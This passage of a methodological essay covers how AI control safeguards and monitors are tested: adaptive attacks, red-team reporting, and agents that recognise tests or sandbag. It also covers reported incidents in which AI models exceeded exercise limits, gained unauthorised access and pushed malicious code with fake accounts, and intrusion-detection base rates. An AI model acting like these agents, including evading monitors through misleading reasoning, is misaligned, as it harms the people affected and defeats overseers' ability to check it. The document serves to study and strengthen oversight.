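Adversarial training without the recoding in the second row held in about 50% of cases, so adding the recoding seems to have made the defence worse. Its designers had trained the model against an attack that was too weak.

These results don't show what share of all defences would fail, because the researchers mostly chose which ones to attack. The nine from ICLR 2018 come closest to a fair sample, since Athalye and colleagues took a whole category from one conference. But the results as a whole are strong evidence that a near-zero failure rate in a static test is a poor guide to what an informed attacker can do.

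### Why informed designers kept making the same mistake

Designers in 2017 may not have known to test against adaptive attacks, but those whose work Tramèr and colleagues retested did know, and most had tried. Many had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without considering how their own defence differed. Others had given their attack program a goal that did not quite match success, so the program could reach it without getting past the defence. Better attacks required only tools that were already well known.

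An attack with a mistake in it gives the same result as a good defence. In one of the thirteen cases, the designers had used two similar attacks that normally perform about equally well, but one succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other 32%. Tramèr and colleagues thought the gap suspicious, read the code, and found that the designers had left out a standard step.

The designers had no strong reason to look for that mistake, because the result was the one they wanted. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool". Someone who has spent months making a defence work has to try equally hard to break it. Academic careers probably don't encourage this, since researchers who break their own defence may have nothing to publish. It is also hard to learn how from the literature. Tramèr and colleagues note that earlier papers usually presented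 only the attack that worked, without the failed attempts that led to it.

Many researchers went back to static tests when evaluating defences for language models. Nasr and colleagues judge that these defences are tested worse than image defences were a decade earlier. This is partly because a good test now takes more work. For image defences, researchers could write programs that needed little computation and found strong attacks more reliably than people did. No program yet does this reliably for text, so a good test needs skilled people, and it is much easier to reuse a published list of old attacks.

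Testers can guard against the mistake by testing the attack as well. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying the attack on a system that the tester has deliberately broken, where it ought to succeed, and checking that it does better as its limits are relaxed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a formal check that an attack is strong enough, which could have exposed weak tests of eleven out of thirteen defences that later failed. An attack that fails the check is almost certainly too weak, though passing does not guarantee that it is strong enough.

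The company could do something similar by making a copy of its monitor with a known gap and giving it to the red team without mentioning the gap. If the team doesn't find the gap, its failure to beat the real monitor is little evidence that the monitor is secure.

### Harder targets

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models have made these problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. With images, everyone could agree on how much an attacker was allowed to change and whether the program had given the wrong answer. But an attacker can send a language model any text, and there is no formal definition of "harmful" to settle whether an attack has succeeded.

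Researchers often ask another AI model to judge the replies, but such judges make mistakes, and attackers can fool them too. If a defence filters replies in much the same way as the judge scores them, it will receive a nearly perfect score even if both miss the same harmful replies. Rando and colleagues add that it is difficult to measure how much a defence reduces the model's usefulness when people use the model for an open-ended range of tasks.

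The company can avoid some of this by defining success narrowly, based on whether the red team's planted change entered the codebase. But the possible attacks are still unlimited, so the company can't list every way to write a harmful change.

### Counting attempts and what the attacker learns

Some researchers now report how a test's result depends on what the attacker was allowed to do. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three AI models attack and defend in 21 simulated tasks, such as keeping a password secret. In each of 945 contests, the attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see how its earlier attempts had gone, while the defender started afresh each round. Attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round, depending on which model was defending. Over 15 rounds, their success rate was 7.9% to 16.8%, and it was still rising when the contests ended.

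Repetition alone could explain a rise of that size, because an attack that works 1% of the time has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison on three of the tasks, in which all attackers had 15 attempts. Those who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none. Memory also helped the defender. In another comparison, attackers won 31 of 54 contests against a defender with no memory of earlier rounds and 17 of 54 against one that remembered them.

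They also replayed sequences of attacks that had worked. These succeeded in 67% of trials against the model they had first defeated but in only 12% against the other two. A company that tests its agent with attacks that worked on a different model may therefore conclude that it is much safer than it is. The tasks were simulated and many of the samples were small, so the size of these effects may not carry over to real use, but the effect of the attacker's memory is too large to explain by chance.

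In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) found more failures with an adaptive search than with a fixed list of prompts for every system on which they could compare the two. They warn, however, that the search's failure rate does not estimate how often the system fails in use, because the search concentrates on areas where it has already found failures. A company that wants to know how many mistakes its agent will make next month also needs to test it on a random sample of ordinary work.

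Several papers propose ways to include the attacker's effort in the score. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the number of attempts an attacker would need to succeed on, say, 90% of harmful requests. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives less credit to a successful attack the more steps it took. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures effort in computing operations, but its experiments included no attacks fitted to the defences. Like the time ratings of safes, these figures depend on the attacks people tried. The easiest attack a tester finds takes at least as much effort as the easiest attack that exists, so such a score can easily make a system look harder to attack than it is.

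Athalye and colleagues doubt that the attacker's effort should count at all. If one defence can be broken in one second and another in ten, they consider the second no more robust than the first. Nasr and colleagues regard a day of computing on ordinary hardware as no real barrier. They are right about computing time, because a determined attacker can buy more of it, but the number of attempts an attack needs should count when the defender can limit attempts.

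Suppose, as before, that the company's protocol stops 81 in 100 harmful changes. If the company shuts the agent down the first time it catches one, an agent that tries has a 19% chance of succeeding before it is caught. If failed attempts have no consequences, five attempts give the agent a 65% chance of at least one success, even if it learns nothing from its failures. The company can decide what happens after a failed attempt, even though it can't easily make its agent less ingenious.

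Hardly anyone has tested for attacks that build up slowly. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for threats that accumulate across sessions. An agent would pose such a threat if it spread a harmful alteration over twenty innocent-looking changes made in different sessions. Only Chu classified the papers, so the detailed counts are uncertain.

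### Is the worst case realistic?

Few real attackers are as skilled or patient as these researchers, so one could reasonably object that the worst case is unrealistic. Rando and colleagues discuss two versions of this objection. Newer models seem harder to attack, and layers of imperfect safeguards may make a successful attack unlikely enough. They reply that most of the progress has been against average attacks, and that most models still give harmful answers under determined attack. Carlini and colleagues concede that when attacks are unlikely and mistakes do little harm, a defence may not be worth any loss of accuracy in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a filter that stops only unskilled attackers can still be useful.

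The formula already accounts for realism, because *A* contains only feasible attacks. A company can exclude an attack it considers far-fetched, but it should give a reason that others can check, for example that the agent has no access to the monitor's past decisions.

Realism also matters when a red team succeeds, because the lower bound holds only if the attacks it tried belong to *A*. If the company gives its red team advantages that the agent could never have, the team may succeed more often than the agent ever could. Compared with an ordinary team's results, such a team's success is less alarming and its failure more reassuring.

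For serious harm, the worst feasible attack is still the right thing to test. An agent that submits a million changes a month can wait for a good opportunity, and it may need to succeed only once. For common, minor harms, the company would do better to measure what usually happens.

### Bacteria adapt too

Geer thought "sentient opponents" set security apart from other sciences, and Herley and van Oorschot answered that disease researchers also study organisms that evolve. If biologists can learn from ordinary experiments on organisms that adapt, perhaps security researchers need no special rules.

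Biologists do adjust their methods, however. Microbiologists expose bacteria to rising doses of a drug to see how quickly resistance appears, which is a kind of adaptive test. Health authorities review the composition of flu vaccines every year because the virus keeps changing, so a trial from ten years ago may not describe this winter's vaccine. The comparison with biology supports adaptive testing and suggests that every result about a safeguard should include the test date and the version of the system tested.

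The comparison with bacteria is less helpful for predicting what the opponent will do next. Researchers can measure how often resistance arises in bacteria and expect roughly the same rate next month. An intelligent adversary can plan several steps ahead and hold back a method until it matters, so the company can't extrapolate from the agent's past attempts with the same confidence.

### What a control test has to state

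When a company reports that its red team failed to get a harmful change accepted, the result is hard to interpret unless the company also says what the attackers knew, including whether they had seen the monitor's code, its past decisions and the reviewers' instructions. Readers also need to know whether the company has changed the monitor since the test.

The company should report how many people took part in the attack, how skilled they were, how long they worked, and which AI models and computing resources they used. It should separately report the number of attempts and what the attackers learned from each, because Jain and colleagues found that 15 attempts with memory were far more effective than 15 without.

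The attackers' incentives matter because a half-hearted attack can make a weak defence look strong. Engineers who built the monitor may not want to break it, whereas outsiders paid for each success have a strong reason to try. An AI model used as an attacker may refuse some of the work, as Jain and colleagues note, or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The company should also say what incentives it assumes the agent has in real use, particularly what happens to the agent after a failed attempt.

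Finally, the company should set a stopping rule before the test begins. Otherwise it can stop while the results look good, or continue after every repair until a red team happens to fail. A fixed budget is a simple rule, but the company should also report when the red team's successes occurred, because they may still have been increasing when the test ended.

Suppose four outside engineers with full access to the monitor's code and past decisions spend four weeks on the test and earn a bonus for each success. They make 400 attempts, see the outcome of each, and stop on the agreed date. Twelve attempts, or 3%, get a harmful change past the monitor, but nine of those twelve use a single attack that the engineers found in the last week and tried 30 times. The company should repeat that attack on fresh cases. If the result holds, it should report that the worst attack succeeds at least 30% of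 the time, and recognize that a fifth week might have uncovered something worse.

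## How testing an AI differs from testing against human attackers

The four engineers who attacked the company's monitor stood in for its agent. Security testers nearly always need stand-ins, because the people who will attack a system won't help test it. Researchers have long doubted that they could model a creative attacker well enough for experiments, especially against a new design. An AI company can instead run its possible adversary in tests, because that adversary is a program on the company's own computers.

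### An adversary the company can run again

A company can run tests on its AI agent that a bank can't run on burglars. It can start a hundred copies of the agent from the same point in the same task, then change one sentence of the instructions, start another hundred, and see what difference the change made. It can also order the agent to attack and examine the internal activity behind each answer.

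Repeating a test is useful because a model does not act the same way every time. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the Anthropic model Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. If every run carried the same risk, a tester who stopped after three runs would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

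A developer can also search the record of what its models have already done, and no employer has a comparable record of its staff's work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search, made after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in separate incidents. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The scan found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. But a search can miss incidents. Anthropic's earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a set that contained the fourth incident.

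### Why employers seldom test their staff this way

The closest human counterpart to a hostile AI agent is an untrusted insider. In a conversation with the AI control researcher Buck Shlegeris, *Control & Computer Security* (2025), the retired FBI agent Steve Kelly described how the US government guards against such insiders. Agencies vet people before hiring them and limit what each can see. They also assume that some bad employees will get through, so they run insider-threat programmes to look for them.

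Agencies readily test procedures. Airport security officials, for example, send forbidden items through their own checkpoints to see whether screeners notice. Testing a person's loyalty is much harder. Kelly said it would be highly unusual to pick an employee at random and try to get them to sell secrets, because investigators need grounds for suspicion before they mount a sting. They also have to avoid entrapment, which means inducing someone to commit an offence they weren't otherwise inclined to commit. He pointed out that employees, unlike AI models, have constitutional rights. Fake phishing emails are a common exception, since they test employees who aren't under suspicion. Kelly had fallen for one himself and had never heard of anyone being fired for it.

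Stings are also expensive, and investigators learn about only one person from each. Shlegeris argued that an AI developer can spread the expense over far more work. He compared a widely used model to an employee who lives for a million years, whose employer could justify devoting 1,000 person-years to sting operations on them.

An AI model has no rights, so there is no legal objection to entrapping it. But if the company orders its agent to attack and the agent obeys, the company still doesn't know whether the agent would ever attack unprompted. That missing evidence would ruin a prosecutor's case, but it matters much less for AI control, because the company's claim is only about what happens if the agent tries to attack, and the company can test that by ordering it to try.

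### Agents that recognise a test

A human red team normally wants to win, but an AI agent may have other aims and may be able to tell that it is in a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 AI models can distinguish tests from real use, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. For each of the three developers of closed models in the study, the newest model scored highest.

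The figures depend on how researchers measure them. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in the models' ratings of real transcripts depended on which model had produced the transcript. Questions that brought out one model's ability sometimes left another doing little better than chance. The models were also answering a direct question about a transcript, so the study does not establish how often an agent considers whether it is being tested during a task.

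An agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six models with publicly available weights. In every model, a simple measurement of at least one layer could separate test prompts from real users' prompts, with a score above 70% on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had noticed a test. Searching an agent's output for remarks about testing could therefore miss many cases in which it recognises one. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test prompts came from standard question sets and the real ones from ordinary chats, so the measurement may partly have picked up differences in subject or style.

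An agent that recognizes a test can distort the result in either direction. It may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions won't have consequences. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

A model's good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret if the model can detect that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. Models that don't sabotage research would produce this result, but so would models that do so only when they don't detect a test. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because its outputs referred to being tested too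 often for the results to be reliable.

Hidden tests are a good way to detect habitual misbehaviour, but not a rare act of sabotage. Suppose the company hides 500 tests among a month's million code changes, and the agent recognises 90% of them. If the agent misbehaves whenever it thinks the work is real, it will do so in the 50 tests it failed to recognise, and the company will find out. But if it makes only one harmful change all month, the chance that this change falls in one of those 50 tests is about 1 in 20,000. Even if the agent could not recognise any tests, the chance would be only about 1 in 2,000.

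Ordering the agent to attack avoids this problem, since the agent already knows about the test, but it can still spoil the result by sandbagging. If it holds back, the red team's lower bound on the risk will be even lower. To check for this, the company can have skilled people or a different model attempt the same attacks, or train the agent further at attacking. It can also compare the agent's attacks with its honest work of similar difficulty. If the agent writes excellent code but clumsy sabotage, it may be holding back. These checks can't prove that the agent did its best.

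Researchers can also change a model's internal activity. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing the activity associated with recognizing a test changed how models behaved on safety tests. In principle, the company could use this to see how its agent acts when it does not recognize that it is being tested. The method is still crude. When Heidari and colleagues changed one model's internal activity too much, it began to return empty answers.

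### Replaying the July incident

AISI's investigation of its own incident is the best example of what reruns can reveal. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. AISI reported that the attempt caused no real-world harm and acknowledged that its test design was partly responsible. The researchers said they did not yet know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action" (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

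Investigators who question a human suspect have to rely on the suspect's answers and any other evidence they can find. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI returned to the moment before the attack and changed what the model knew.

During long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They corrected wording that described real people as simulated, then let copies of the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program generated plausible responses to the copies' actions, so none of them reached the internet.

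The researchers added between 0 and 16 clarifications to the summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise or that the model was using the real internet. They ran 25 copies at each of nine levels of clarification, for 225 runs per model. Separately, they asked the model direct questions, including whether an attack would harm a real person.

Once the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs even when the summary contained all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

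These runs are strong evidence against the most innocent explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked the facts. Giving it the facts alone did not greatly reduce the attacks, but an explicit prohibition did. AISI could separate these effects only because it could repeatedly put the same adversary in the same position. For the company, the lesson is that an agent's sensible answers about what it should do are poor evidence of what it will do halfway through a difficult task.

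Other models behaved like Mythos 5. Six of the seven models compared frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they answered that it would harm a real person. The seventh, a later Anthropic model called Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

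Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons the models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One common reason was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers also have such files. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. The researchers describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at completing the task, and suspect that training rewarded it. Such reasoning could also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

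### What the replays could not settle

AISI still doesn't know what Mythos 5 believed. Its evidence is the model's written reasoning and answers, which conflict with each other and sometimes with the model's actions. The evidence for the suspicion about training is also indirect, because AISI lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. The tests covered only cybersecurity challenges, so they don't show whether the company's agent would behave the same way when writing ordinary code.

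The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it suspected a simulation too often. They included it in a second experiment, which gave eight models 100 invented scenarios with similar temptations. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. It was right, so it might have acted differently on the real internet.

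Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation, because models also reach that conclusion during real work. OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic. If the same share applied to the company's agent, it would make about 7,600 changes a month while thinking they might not be real.

Running a real adversary is also dangerous in a way that modelling one theoretically is not. After the incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its testing only after tightening control of internet access and starting to monitor tests in real time. A sealed simulation is safer, but it may give the agent more clues that its environment is simulated.

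### Copies and successors

An employer learns almost nothing about one employee's honesty by testing another's. Copies of an AI model are much more alike, so testing a few gives evidence about all of them, but a weakness in one is probably in the rest too.

An employer that suspects someone can revoke that person's access. A company that catches one copy of its AI agent sabotaging code has reason to suspect every copy, and as Shlegeris observed, it is hard to fire everybody at once. Copies might also act together without communicating. If the agent sabotages code only in a rare situation, every copy in that situation may do so on the same day, after months without an attempt.

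The safeguards are also weaker if the company builds its monitors from one model, because the monitors may miss the same harmful changes. Two monitors that each miss 15 in 100 harmful changes would together miss about two if their mistakes were independent, but 15 if their mistakes were identical.

The similarity between testing an AI and testing against human attackers ends when a new model replaces the old one. In the 100 scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, but its successor, Mythos 5.1, in only 0.3%. The rate rose across OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. A company that tested only GPT-5.5 before switching to GPT-6 Astra would have relied on a seriously misleading result.

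It is also unclear whether Mythos 5.1 is as much safer as the figures indicate. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. AISI could not tell how much the later models had improved and how much they had become better at recognising the test. This problem may get worse. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee leading models were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

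### Where this leaves AI control

Modelling the attacker has long been difficult. Running the actual agent makes this easier, and makes it much easier to find out what caused an attack. The company can also repeat the whole set of tests more easily when a new model arrives, although it may have to rewrite those that the new model recognises.

The red team still cannot try every attack. Two other problems are mostly new. The AI may deliberately fail its own test, and the company may have to suspect a whole workforce of near-identical copies at once.

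AI control researchers are therefore better able than security researchers to learn whether an adversary could get past the safeguards, provided they can make it try hard, but they are not clearly better able to learn whether it would try without being told to. The company should base its claim mainly on attacks the agent was told to carry out, and give little weight to the agent's good behaviour in tests it might have recognised.

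## Whether test data resemble real use

When the company orders its agent to attack, the red team mixes the harmful code changes with harmless ones and counts how many the monitor flags. The score depends on both kinds of change. If all the harmful changes came from one new account, for example, the monitor might catch them by the account name and miss the same changes in ordinary use. Adding more harmful changes from that account would make the score more precise but would not improve its external validity, which is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test.

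Security researchers learned how much this matters from intrusion detection, the automatic detection of attacks in network traffic. Like the company's monitor, an intrusion detector examines many events, nearly all harmless, and flags a few for people to check. Some detectors look for patterns of known attacks. Others, called anomaly detectors, learn what is normal on a network and flag whatever is unusual.

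### An air force base that did not exist

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US Defense Department research agency that had funded their development. The laboratory's engineers generated the test traffic themselves because they did not want to attack working Air Force computers and wanted to share the data with other researchers without exposing anyone's secrets.

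*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes a small, isolated network built to represent the fictional Eyrie Air Force Base. Programs simulated programmers, secretaries and managers sending mail, browsing websites and logging in to distant computers, and modified software made a few machines look like thousands. The network's engineers matched the volume of traffic, the mix of services and the daily rhythm to measurements from a small Air Force base. They then attacked a handful of the machines, launching more than 300 attacks of 38 types in 1998 and more than 200 of 58 types in 1999.

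In 1998 the best detectors caught about 80% of familiar attacks in two of the four categories, but less than 25% of new ones. In 1999 every detector missed ten of the 58 attack types completely.

### What McHugh found missing

John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University considered this the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison, but he argued in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) that nobody could tell whether the results applied to a real network. False alarms come from harmless traffic, and the evaluators had published no evidence that detectors would raise them as often on artificial traffic as on real traffic.

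Real networks carry a lot of "crud", the engineers' term for odd but innocent packets that faulty software produces. As far as McHugh could tell, the evaluators had not considered including any in the test data. A detector that flags odd packets would therefore have looked better in the test than in real use.

The traffic was also light, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on the four days that McHugh checked. One university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500. Lippmann and colleagues accepted that their rates were low for a large site but said the rates matched what they had measured when the project began. The evaluators reported false alarms per day, so a detector that raised ten a day on their traffic might raise a hundred on traffic ten times as heavy.

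McHugh also thought the attacks were unrealistic. The 1998 data contained similar numbers of attacks in each category. For example, there were 114 attacks in which a user gained full control of a machine and 64 probes, in which someone looks for weak points. On real networks, probes were by far the most common type. In the test phase, 45 attacks had the same target, and most of the simulated machines received nothing worse than a probe. A participant could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the machines nobody attacked, although McHugh accused no one of doing so.

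McHugh had shown that evidence was missing, not that the results were wrong. He answered "Perhaps and perhaps not" to the question of whether this mattered, since good experiments often use artificial settings. But he thought the experimenters had to show that the setting had not affected the outcome, for instance with a pilot study. Lippmann and colleagues report that a detector in use at the Air Force had false alarm rates similar to those of a simple keyword-matching system in the 1998 test. This is weak support for the test's realism because it provides no evidence about anomaly detectors, which are the most sensitive to unrealistic traffic. The finding that detectors missed new attacks was more reliable, as McHugh acknowledged, because it hardly depended on the harmless traffic.

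### A detector that could not possibly work

*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) found that the difference between test data and real use did matter, at least for anomaly detectors. Mahoney and Chan compared the artificial traffic with traffic they had recorded at their university department's main server. In two attack-free weeks of the artificial data, requests to open a connection came from only 29 outside addresses. The real server received such requests from 24,924 addresses, and new ones kept appearing. Software connecting to the real server also made mistakes, such as spelling "Connection" with three n's, while the artificial requests were highly regular.

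The attacks also carried accidental marks. Every packet has a counter that each router on its path reduces by one. In many attacks, the counter was one lower than in ordinary traffic, probably because the engineers had generated the attacks on a different machine. A detector could catch these attacks without recognising anything harmful about them.

To find out how much such accidents could help, Mahoney and Chan wrote a detector that, they said, "could not possibly work". It checked a single byte in the first packet of each connection and raised an alarm if that byte's value had never appeared in training. The best version used the third of the four numbers in the sender's IP address. It detected 79 of 177 attacks, or 45%, with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the 1999 evaluation had detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed for, with up to 100 false alarms.

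Public web servers routinely receive requests from unfamiliar addresses, so such an address is not a sign of an attack. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in an equal number of hours of real traffic, this version of the detector detected none of the attacks.

Mahoney and Chan then tested five serious anomaly detectors, four of which they had designed themselves. On the artificial traffic, the detectors made 319 detections, and in about half of them the feature that raised the alarm had a plausible connection with the attack. With real traffic mixed in, the detectors made only 107 detections, about three-quarters of them plausible. One of the researchers' own detectors fell from 128 detections to 41. These proportions are rough because the real traffic came from one server and, as Mahoney and Chan admit, their rules for what counted as plausible were somewhat subjective. The one-byte detector is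 stronger evidence because it doesn't require anyone to judge which detections were plausible.

### Why people kept using the data

More than 90 sites had downloaded the 1998 data by the time Lippmann and colleagues described the 1999 test. The organisers of the KDD Cup, a 1999 data-mining contest, distributed a processed version, which made it easy for people with no background in networks to work on intrusion detection. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) observed in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* that researchers had used the 1999 data widely although its faults were known. In the 2020s researchers were still publishing results on the KDD version, or on a cleaned-up edition called NSL-KDD, even though the traffic dated from 1998.

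Researchers had few alternatives. Real traffic contains private email and passwords, so organisations that publish it remove the contents, which many detectors need. Somebody also has to label the attacks, which for the 1998 data meant annotating every packet of every attack, much of it by hand. And researchers can only compare a new detector with older ones by testing it on the same data, so each new paper gives the next researcher another reason to use that data.

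Mell, Hu and colleagues, including two of the DARPA evaluators, Lippmann and Haines, conceded in *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that nobody had a comprehensive and scientifically rigorous way to test these systems. AI developers could easily end up in the same position. Their agents' transcripts are at least as confidential as network traffic, so researchers may rely for years on the first large public collection of transcripts, whatever its faults.

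### Ten harmful changes in a million

Even a detector that performs as well in use as in a test can disappoint the people who answer its alarms. This is because of the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful.

Suppose that 10 of the company's million monthly changes are harmful. The monitor catches 99% of harmful changes and flags 1% of harmless ones. Each month it will flag about 10 harmful changes and 10,000 harmless ones, so about one in 1,000 flagged changes will be harmful.

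Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. The share of flagged changes that are really harmful is

*b* × *d* / ( *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f* ).

Here *b* is 0.00001, so harmless changes outnumber harmful ones by almost 100,000 to one, and even a small *f* produces far more false alarms than true ones. The table shows the effect of lower false positive rates, assuming the monitor still catches 99% of harmful changes and each review takes ten minutes.

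| False positive rate | Harmless changes flagged per month | Share of flagged changes that are harmful | Review time per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | about 1,700 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | about 170 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | about 18 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | about 3 hours |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 91% | about 2 hours |

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* makes this argument using the example of a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70% would reduce the share of true alarms only from 66% to 58%. Several of the detectors whose published results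 Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high.

He thought people would ignore a detector well before there were too many false alarms to check. No one had studied this in computer security, but research on operators in power stations and mills suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

Rates like these also need a unit. DARPA had set its researchers a target of 0.1% false alarms, and McHugh asked what it was 0.1% of, since a detector may judge single packets or whole sessions. Similarly, the company's monitor may judge single steps or whole changes. If it judges each of the 20 steps the agent takes to produce a change, and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, it may flag about 2% of harmless changes.

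Axelsson's argument is less discouraging for AI control than for an office with one security officer. If a harmful change could cause a disaster, 170 hours of review to find each one might be worthwhile. The greater difficulty would be keeping reviewers alert through about a thousand harmless changes for every harmful one. The company could have another program sort the flagged changes first, as Anthropic does before passing about 50 transcripts a week to people. A program that cleared 99% of the false alarms would leave about 100 a month, but it could do that only if it didn't misclassify the same harmless changes as the monitor.

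The company doesn't know its real base rate, which may be zero for months. It can still predict the number of false alarms, because that depends almost entirely on the harmless changes.

### Why successful detectors stayed in the laboratory

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors that used machine learning, but network operators relied almost entirely on matching known attacks. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain the gap in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning worked well for filtering spam and recommending products, so they asked what made detecting intrusions different.

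Part of their answer is that learning programs are better at recognising things like those they have seen before than at finding something new. An anomaly detector assumes that its training data cover everything normal, the "closed world" of the title, so anything else must be suspicious. But network traffic varies so much, even within one network over a few hours, that new but harmless behaviour turns up constantly.

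Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. An anomaly detector shows only that something is unusual, while the operator needs to know whether it is an attack, which may depend on what the organisation allows. Sommer and Paxson called this a semantic gap, and thought researchers often didn't consider what the operator was supposed to do with an alarm.

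They advised looking for a narrow, well-defined kind of attack and finding out why a detector succeeds or fails, instead of reporting only its score. They thought the most convincing test was whether operators who ran the system on their own network found it helpful. This advice rests on the judgement of two experienced researchers rather than on measurements, but it fits what Mahoney and Chan had found. The one-byte detector did well because it was recognising the simulation, and anyone who had asked why it did so well would soon have discovered this.

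The company has some advantages. It can give its monitor examples of sabotage instead of relying on whatever looks unusual, and a language-model monitor can describe the suspected harm for the reviewer to check. But software teams constantly start new projects and change their habits. An operator's opinion is also weaker evidence about rare sabotage than about everyday attacks, because reviewers might like a monitor that raises few alerts and never learn what it missed.

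### Learning from the future

Researchers usually test a learning program by splitting their data at random, training it on one part and testing it on the rest. If the data span several years, the program learns from examples that are newer than some of the test examples, which no detector in real use can do.

Feargus Pendlebury, Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues measured the effect for programs that detect malicious Android apps in *TESSERACT* (2019). Published scores were as high as 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of malicious apps detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The researchers retested three published detectors on about 129,000 apps spanning three years. One scored about 0.9 when the apps were split randomly into training and test sets, but below 0.6 when every training app was older than every test app and the proportion of malicious apps was realistic.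 Scores generally fell further as the test apps became newer.

If the harmless apps in a test come from one year and the malicious ones from another, a detector can also score well by recognising the year, perhaps from the version of Android an app was written for. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore required both kinds to come from the same period. They also required a realistic proportion of malicious apps in the test, which they estimated at about one in ten. A higher proportion raises the share of alarms that are true, and so the score, without improving the detector.

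### Thirty papers

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), by Daniel Arp, Erwin Quiring and colleagues, measured how common such mistakes were. It checked 30 papers published at leading security conferences over the previous ten years for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper.

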